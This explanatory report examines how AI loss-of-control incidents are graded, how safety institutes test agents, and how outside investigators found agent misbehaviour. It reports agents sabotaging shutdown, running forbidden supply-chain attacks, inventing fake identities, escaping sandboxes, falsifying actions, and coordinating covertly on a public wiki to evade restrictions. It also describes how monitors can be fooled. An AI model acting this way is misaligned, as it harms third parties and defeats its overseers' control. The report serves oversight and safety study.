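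A grade assigned in August is also of little use to a responder in June, so the table grades the incident twice, first on what OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June and then on what was public by the end of August. Except for the level 2 that IST itself assigned, the grades are only one reading of each scale. The table also includes two other scales. MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* covers AI incidents in general and scores their harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An earlier Eurasia Review article specifically on loss of control distinguishes an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and a system that nobody can bring back under control.

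| Scale | On 27 June | By the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| IST's levels | 1, or 3 if two indicators in a test are enough | 2 according to IST; 3 or 4 on a literal reading |
| Gruetzemacher's classes | Below loss of control | Below loss of control by definition; Class 0 by response |
| US guidance (not yet written) | Near-miss or control incident | Control incident |
| International AI Safety Report's definition | Not loss of control | Not loss of control |
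| MIT's harm score | Little or no harm to score | Depends on the cost and the data exposed |
| Eurasia Review's distinctions | Unauthorised action | Failed intervention, since the fix of 5 July did not hold |

The scales disagree mainly because they measure different things. IST counts kinds of behaviour and places where they occur. Gruetzemacher and the Safety Report consider how hard it would be to regain control, and MIT considers the damage. The US guidance and the Eurasia Review article start from the limits that an agent crossed, which makes them the most useful on 27 June, when the agents had clearly crossed a limit but there was not yet much harm to measure.

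None of the scales has a threshold for how many agents are involved or what they can do together, although IST mentions coordination at level 3. Stuart Russell considers the agents' collective behaviour the most worrying aspect of the July incident. Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control* quotes him as saying that about a thousand communicating agents produced behaviour that no single agent could have. Grading each agent separately would miss that behaviour.

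### Overlapping indicators and false alarms

Several of IST's indicators overlap. Hiding a mistake could count as deception or self-preservation, and resisting a change of goals could be self-preservation or scheming. When the agent in AISI's tests invented people to press a maintainer into approving its code, that one plan displayed three indicators. IST recognises that indicators often appear together. It also explicitly separates resource acquisition, which covers only external assets, from drift, which includes changes to a system's own design. But it doesn't say how to count one action that fits several definitions.

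This matters because requiring two indicators is a good protection against false alarms only when they are independent. Suppose each of the seven has a 2% chance of appearing wrongly in a harmless run. The chance of at least one false indication is about 13%:

1 − 0.98^7 ≈ 0.13

The chance of at least two is much lower, about 0.8%:

1 − 0.98^7 − 7 × 0.02 × 0.98^6 ≈ 0.008

If graders always record deception and scheming together, any false alarm about one produces two indications, and the chance of reaching two rises to about 2.4%. Among 10,000 harmless runs, that means around 240 false alarms, compared with about 80 if the indicators were independent. Counting separate actions would be safer than counting labels.

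Some indicators are also so broad that ordinary product failures qualify. IST's examples of goal misgeneralisation include a chatbot that learned to agree with users because they rated agreement highly, and AI-written code with security holes. If the chatbot also systematically misled users, it would show two indicators and reach level 3, above IST's grade for the Hugging Face break-in. Both failures deserve attention, but a security team alerted to every insecure line of code would soon start ignoring the alerts.

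### Evidence from laboratories and harm already done

IST counts both laboratory results and real incidents as indications. In one of its examples, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it for every model. These tests were designed to find out what models can do, so they do not measure how often such sabotage happens in use.

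Yet several research findings about the same indicator are enough for level 2, so in principle the level could rise because more researchers ran experiments, even if models behaved no differently. The level might already have been 2 in February. That month's report stated that all seven indicators had appeared in research and in production, which seems to satisfy level 2, although IST declined to give the current level. If the level was already 2 then, the summer's break-ins did not raise it. IST could largely solve this problem by publishing separate levels for research evidence and real use.

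Harm is a poor trigger because it comes late. IST concedes that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* partly avoids this problem by calling potential danger an "AI hazard" and reserving "AI incident" for actual harm. One proposal for international escalation would treat a developer's loss of control as urgent before anyone confirms harm.

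Harm scales are still useful for comparing cases afterwards, if used carefully. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* lists ten categories of harm, from physical injury to privacy infringement, and does not claim that the same score means equal harm in different categories. A level 3 loss of privacy therefore can't be treated as equal to a level 3 injury, and adding the two scores would make little sense.

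Gruetzemacher links harm to action by proposing that people impose a class of containment once the damage to society is roughly as great as the damage the containment itself would do. Taken literally, this has them wait until the damage is done and then pay for the shutdown as well. In discussing Class 2 he compares the shutdown's cost with the threat, which is a better test because it looks ahead. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the further loss that action would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. The alarm therefore needs to be true with a probability of at least:

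cost of acting ÷ further loss prevented

One alarm threshold cannot suit every response, because responses differ in what they cost and how much damage they could prevent. In an invented example, if pausing a run costs $20,000 and could prevent a $10 million break-in, the pause is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 is real. If closing a cloud region costs $2 billion and could prevent $50 billion of damage, at least one alarm in 25 would have to be real. Gruetzemacher reaches much the same conclusion: he favours automatic breakers where people can reset them cheaply, but wants extremely high confidence and the highest political authorisation before a Class 2 shutdown.

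The Singapore Consensus calls this tension an "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from the International AI Safety Report. Early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a risk. The dilemma is much less severe for small, reversible measures. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI could have paused one test run without knowing whether it was facing level 1 or level 4.

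Better records would also help graders agree. IST observed that the summer's disclosures varied in detail and asked what a standard form should look like. Eurasia Review suggests recording an agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it, and the effects. OpenAI's responders could have filled in the first three on 27 June. The containment field would have been empty, and someone might have asked why it was.

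## How safety institutes test models and coordinate with one another

Most public bodies that might apply shared criteria can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. What they learn about a model's tendency to escape control therefore depends on their access as well as the quality of their tests.

### Who can insist on a test

The UK's AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has also signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon build itself without human control, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In October his government had begun considering new legal protections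 against loss of control. The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) cover essential services and incident reports, but include no duty to submit models for testing.

However, AISI has gained unusual access through goodwill. As a trusted testing partner, it can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking.

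The US centre, CAISI, also depends on companies' consent and has much less money. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired and fired a director within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. Since then the centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Some critics fear that the White House will mute unwelcome findings, while others hope that being close to the president will bring the centre more money and attention.

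A separate American procedure covers models' hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake, and proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September.

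The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require developers to let it test their models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can first ask a developer for documents. If these do not show whether the developer complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

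But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Office would probably have trouble demanding access to an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. AISI, by contrast, regularly sees models before release because developers invite it to. A developer can also comply with a legal demand without giving much help on how to get the best performance out of its model.

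Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Japan's is part of a public information-technology agency. Neither regulates developers, and both have influence mainly through the methods and guidance they produce.

| Institute | Can it compel a test? | Access and resources |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | Agreements with developers; roughly $80 million a year |
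| US CAISSI | No | Voluntary access; $10 million a year; no permanent director |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Interface or source code; may appoint outside experts |
| Singapore AISI | No | University research staff; leads joint tests |
| Japan AISI | No | Staff in a public agency; takes part in joint tests |

The American arrangement is the easiest to change because each administration can largely decide what the centre is for until Congress establishes it in law. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

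### One test, from access to publication

OpenAI cooperated with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra by supplying the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off. AISI gave the model a security-testing task in a simulation and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. One of the agents in AISI's own July incident had tried this on a real project. This time the environment had no internet access, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains, so the software, its maintainers and their accounts were simulated.

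GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures exclude runs in which a model attempted an out-of-scope attack but failed.

The two percentages match 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each. If those were the actual counts and the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about six times in a thousand. The rates themselves would be less certain, since with 14 successes in 48 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 43%.

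AISI also tested whether Astra had misunderstood the limits. When new instructions restricted the task to a list of local systems, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer running agents could use these requests as a warning sign, since they are easy to log and come before the attack, but answering them automatically misses the chance to intervene.

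OpenAI reported much more favourable results for the same model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, because ordinary coding gives a model less reason to attack anyone than a difficult hacking task does.

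Greater skill could also explain part of the difference. For example, if Sol attempted attacks in 38% of runs and completed a sixth of them, while Astra attempted attacks in 35% of runs and completed five-sixths of them, Sol would complete attacks in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, although Astra tried slightly less often. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often, including creating fake identities to deceive developers. Publishing attempt rates alongside completion rates would make it easier to tell a change in inclination from a change in ability.

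AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that Astra may have been aware it was in a simulation. This worry is practical because, in April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and found that it could identify the institute by name, infer who was operating it, and reconstruct a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

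OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Its system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, already described independent tests with the same features: simulated attacks on maintainers, fake identities, and a model that sometimes went ahead without human approval. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out these findings. AISI published its own account on 28 September. It had found the behaviour in time to inform the release decision, which OpenAI made.

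### A test that lasted one round

AISI spent five months building its next major test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on the first attempt. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

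In AISI's hardened cyber range, the model had to take administrative control of the network's research systems. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

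A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no log-in credentials. The developers' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections were off. The network had no cloud services or real users, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that AISI ran all the tests without internet access.

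For loss of control, the test's most important omission was active defence. The network had automated protection on individual machines but no security team and no human or AI incident response. The test therefore shows that these models can get through a hardened network, but not how soon a competent organisation would notice them. It also doesn't show whether the models would try to break in without being told to, because AISI had instructed them to do so.

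AISI published the findings on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that Burnham had seen the findings before he spoke on 30 November. It also reports OpenAI's statement that the released model had stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested. The British government therefore learned of the findings before the public did, which is sensible if it uses the time to warn people who run vulnerable systems.

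### From safety to measurement

The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a renewed focus on long-term priorities and named the UK as the network's coordinator.

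By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names. A network devoted to measurement was probably easier for the Trump administration to support, and the US centre, by then called CAISI, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" within it (CAISI, 2026). Better measurement is still useful for safety, but members can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on what to do about the result, and the network's stated aims do not include watching for incidents.

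Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and presented the network's first guidance on best practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance, keep logs and find errors. It is mainly for independent evaluators, and the next priority is agents.

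France's institute argued that evaluators with little time or money should first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This is especially good advice for loss-of-control tests, because an alarming percentage is of limited use if nobody has said beforehand what percentage would stop a release.

### The third joint exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's most detailed attempt to test agents together. Every member except the US took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. Because agent testing was so new, the participants cared more about methodological problems than about the models' scores.

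Singapore's strand tested two models as agents, a large one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights, in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. There were 79 tasks for each of the two risks. Most came from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten of its own. If both models attempted all 158 tasks in all nine languages, people had 2,844 records to assess.

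The tasks could lead the agent to cause harm in three ways. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In the rest, the request was innocent but vague, or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed. For example, a user might ask the agent to post a set of messages, one of which included a password. The agent could pass by leaving the password out or by asking what to do.

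Refusing an innocent task counted as failing it. This stops a model from earning a perfect score by refusing everything, but it also means that a model that leaks passwords may have the same pass rate as one that is merely unhelpful.

To compare languages fairly, the participants kept as much the same as possible. Singapore ran the main tests with the same simple agent software and definitions of success, and gave the others annotation guides. Some of the public collections used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the same action could produce different answers. The participants wrote fixed tools by hand instead. They also translated the tools, which took more discussion than translating the tasks because programmers who speak different languages mix English into their code differently.

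Two other models, and then people, judged each agent's work. The judges read the whole record: the task, the agent's reasoning, each tool use and the final answer. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who see the 2026 incidents partly as a failure of ordinary security, told the Associated Press that an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

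The participants calculated a discrepancy rate by dividing the number of tasks on which a judge and a person gave different verdicts by the number the person could assess. This rate does not show whether the judge missed failures or wrongly failed good runs. Suppose people find that an agent failed 10 tasks out of 100. A judge that detects five of those failures and wrongly fails five good runs has a discrepancy rate of 10%. A judge that passes every run has the same rate but detects none of the failures.

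The human verdicts were not fully independent either, because annotators could consult the AI judges' assessments. This saves time but may bias annotators towards the judges' answers and make the judges look better than they are. The calculation also leaves out cases that people could not assess, although the judges could not abstain. Those ambiguous cases might matter most when monitoring real agents. A later exercise could hide the AI verdicts from some annotators and report missed failures separately from false alarms.

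The institutes improved their methods between rounds. An earlier exercise had used one AI judge, so they used two to compare the judges with each other as well as with people. They also translated the judges' instructions to see whether this affected the judges' reasoning, and recorded faults that a pass-or-fail score would hide, such as an agent claiming to refuse a harmful task while carrying it out. In the cybersecurity strand, they analysed how task wording and bugs in the test machines affected results. Without these checks, an evaluator may conclude that a model is safe when it failed a task only because the test machine was broken.

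### What the institutes get from cooperating

The clearest benefit of coordination is that institutes can share the work. No single institute has native speakers of all nine languages or experts in every risk. The Zero Energy test took five months to build and may already be too easy for the next OpenAI model, so institutes would waste a lot of work if each built its own tests.

Institutes that coordinate their testing also get results that others can compare. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes which tasks it can solve, and even how fast AI seems to be improving. Two institutes that test the same model with different limits could therefore reach different conclusions without either making an error. Common rules for limits, logs and scoring make such disagreements much easier to resolve.

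Cooperation between institutes works best when few parties have to consent. The UK and US institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, and did so with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. They didn't need Moonshot's permission because Kimi K3's weights are openly available. But once a model's weights are public, an institute that finds a dangerous tendency can only warn people about it.

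Secrecy limits what members can share. Some of it is justified, since a published hacking test may teach attackers and can leak into the training data of later models. Canada's institute recommends disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding the dangerous details. The American procedure withholds more. If the standard is classified, another institute cannot repeat the measurement or learn why a model did or did not meet it.

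The members also have different priorities for testing. Britain and the US increasingly treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, the EU needs evidence that would support enforcement, and Singapore has put much of its effort into testing how agents behave in different languages. These aims are compatible, but they lead members to assign scarce staff to different tests, only some of which address whether people can keep control of an agent.

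The network's guidance covers how to test, but its members have no common pass mark for loss of control. There is no agreement on whether a result of 29.2% in AISI's simulation is too high for release, or whether 6.3% was acceptable. The answer would depend on how many agents a developer runs and on safeguards, since the public version of Astra has filters that the tested version lacked. A common rule could at least require developers to explain, before release, why a result above some level would not carry over to ordinary use.

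Britain's AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has also called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026).

China is the most important country outside the network, because its companies produce some of the strongest openly available models. India is also outside it, although it hosted the international AI summit in February 2026. Germany takes part only through the EU, but it signed a separate statement on safety and security research with Britain in June.

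AI companies are not members of the network, and some cooperate with individual institutes more than others. Meta and xAI are not among the partners in AISI's public list of its work, though either could have an unannounced arrangement. Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code is voluntary, but the AI Office can still demand access to any general-purpose model that Meta puts on the European market.

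## What outsiders can find: independent investigators and public traces

When a safety institute tests a model, it learns what the model does in an environment the institute built. To learn what agents have done elsewhere, an outsider needs either the developer's records or something the agents left in public. METR has examined records inside several companies. Others have searched social media and the open web, where volunteers found thousands of messages OpenAI's agents had written to one another.

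### METR's survey of four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the researchers examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether those attempts could succeed despite safeguards. Their evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges.

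METR's main conclusion was that agents at these companies may well have been both able and inclined to set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps working on its own when nobody has approved it or knows about it. But it concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made stopping it a high priority. OpenAI had authorised the July test runs, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, but they followed a similar course. The agents pursued their own project for days while nobody was looking for it, and OpenAI began stopping the runs within hours of the 19 July alert.

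As evidence of motive, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

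Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts don't show whether its models misbehaved more often. The companies privately contributed only two incidents, few for an assessment with such unusual access. METR warns that the companies may have withheld or missed much worse ones.

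One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model to test the company's monitors. The researcher could disable or fool them with modest effort. But a monitor that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion depends on models writing down their plans, and by September OpenAI was reporting that Astra's reasoning revealed much less than its predecessors' had.

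### Six days at OpenAI

After the July incident, Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attackers but could not show what share of agents joined in. By the third visit, OpenAI had added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board.

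To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. For the rest, they had the messages but not the reasoning behind them. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Before this work, early reports had described an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

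Three investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent submitting malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

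The investigators found falsified actions in 7% of transcripts, which is probably an undercount because their automated search missed at least one known case.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except what they noted in the text.

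The limited scope was a more serious restriction. OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own infrastructure, its safeguards and its plans for fixing them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes several critics of these terms, including Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because OpenAI kept the transcripts and says it encrypted and locked away the research model rather than deleting it. But the investigators still could not run that model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

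The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already set out what a proper root-cause investigation would need. The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of those requirements.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
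| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

### Guests and embedded evaluators

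METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 in this case. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks the greater problem is that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in again, and they acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been different without that concern.

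Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants the law to require, would have more time and would not have to request each dataset. One with near-employee access might have come across the agents' notes on OpenAI's package server in May. But embedded evaluators would also spend months among the people whose work they were judging. If the developer could choose them, dismiss them or edit their findings, they would be no more independent than METR was in August, and possibly less. It would help if they had fixed appointments and a right to publish, and if someone other than the developer decided what counts as a trade secret.

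Security is another difficulty. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, one of two security incidents at the organisation this year. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with deep access to several rival developers would be a much more attractive target.

### Transcripts that users post

Open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information, needs no invitation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, uses it to run the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for transcripts that people have posted of AI systems misbehaving. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method and its results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

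1. A program searched X for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. It collected 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these, including the text in screenshots, and scored the evidence out of 9. A score of 5 meant that misalignment or concealment was a better explanation than an ordinary error. 895 posts scored at least 5.
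4. After merging reports of the same event and removing experiments, the team had 698 incidents.

The total is sensitive to the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, widely used charting software, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him.

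Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so incidents per thousand of these posts rose from about 2.1 to 6.0. Growing discussion of the subject therefore cannot explain the whole increase. But people may also have been using more agents, and the Observatory has no count of agents in use.

The team tested its scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined verdict at 0.77. Combining two verdicts removes some of each reviewer's error, so the higher figure does not show that the model is a better judge than a person. Agreement also does not show that a post is genuine, since a good forgery could fool both reviewers and the model.

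Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Any single report may be wrong, but a sudden cluster deserves investigation, and it seems right to use the Observatory the same way.

The Observatory's sample is also narrow. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. An exception came from an Australian gym member, whose agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The agent apologised but could not restore the other person's position. The Observatory would have missed this case if the user had not noticed it or had been too embarrassed to post about it.

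### Twelve traces, and one that was missing

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 observable traces, starting with user transcripts. Drawing on 14 interviews, they rate how feasible each trace would be for outsiders to collect and how much it would help with detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High |
| Doing far more than a task needs, or using great sophistication for a trivial goal | High | High |
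| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low; high with a regulator's access | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Vendors' security practices | Medium | Medium |
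| Recurring habits in how agents set up infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Oddities in how decisions get made | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

These are expert judgements that nobody had tested against a confirmed incident. By 23 June, the date on Bollinger and colleagues' study, OpenAI's agents had been writing to one another on a public website for a month, which amounted to an unplanned test. None of the 12 traces covers messages that agents leave for other agents.

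### The German wiki

The website was DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone could edit. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective published their discovery on 4 September. Agents working on web research tasks had used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they had permission to use the web, so there was no sandbox escape to detect.

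tbreak gives 24 May as the date of their first successful edit. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts, and Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* puts the number of names the agents gave themselves at 3,700. On such a quiet site, this activity was obvious to anyone who looked. The wiki's moderators did notice, and began deleting pages in June, whereupon the agents made backups. But it took 103 days from the first successful edit for anyone to tell the public what the messages were.

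The researchers had good but circumstantial evidence of who was responsible. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, though anyone could have chosen those names. Much of the traffic came through Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Server logs also recorded visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the agents' activity stopped abruptly afterwards. The researchers inferred that employees had found the messages and stopped the agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had learned of the incident.

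The search went much faster once people knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding further sites, the first within hours. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had found at least 12 more by 9 September. These included a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and text-sharing sites where agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. The agents used very sophisticated means to pursue a trivial goal, but nobody could have recognised this before finding the messages.

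The investigators at OpenAI had come close to the same discovery. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to improvise unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators mentioned this in a footnote to their report of 26 August, nine days before the Nightingale collective published. But they had agreed not to investigate whether the July behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

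Incident databases were less reliable, even after the discovery. The OECD's automated monitor created two entries for the wiki case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. Both dates are wrong, and a researcher counting entries would find two incidents instead of one. Databases that rely on news reports also favour newsworthy cases, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, and can take months to add them. They also cover far more than loss of control. In late September, the AI Incident Database's home page featured a former police officer who had used licence-plate cameras to track a woman.

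### What each finds, and what both miss

An invited investigation starts only after somebody has noticed an incident, so it cannot speed up detection of that incident, but it can explain what happened, sometimes quickly. The investigators at OpenAI published 49 days after the main message board appeared, less than half the time it took for the wiki to be discovered. Public searches can in principle find an incident within minutes, but only if they cover the right site and somebody recognises what is on it.

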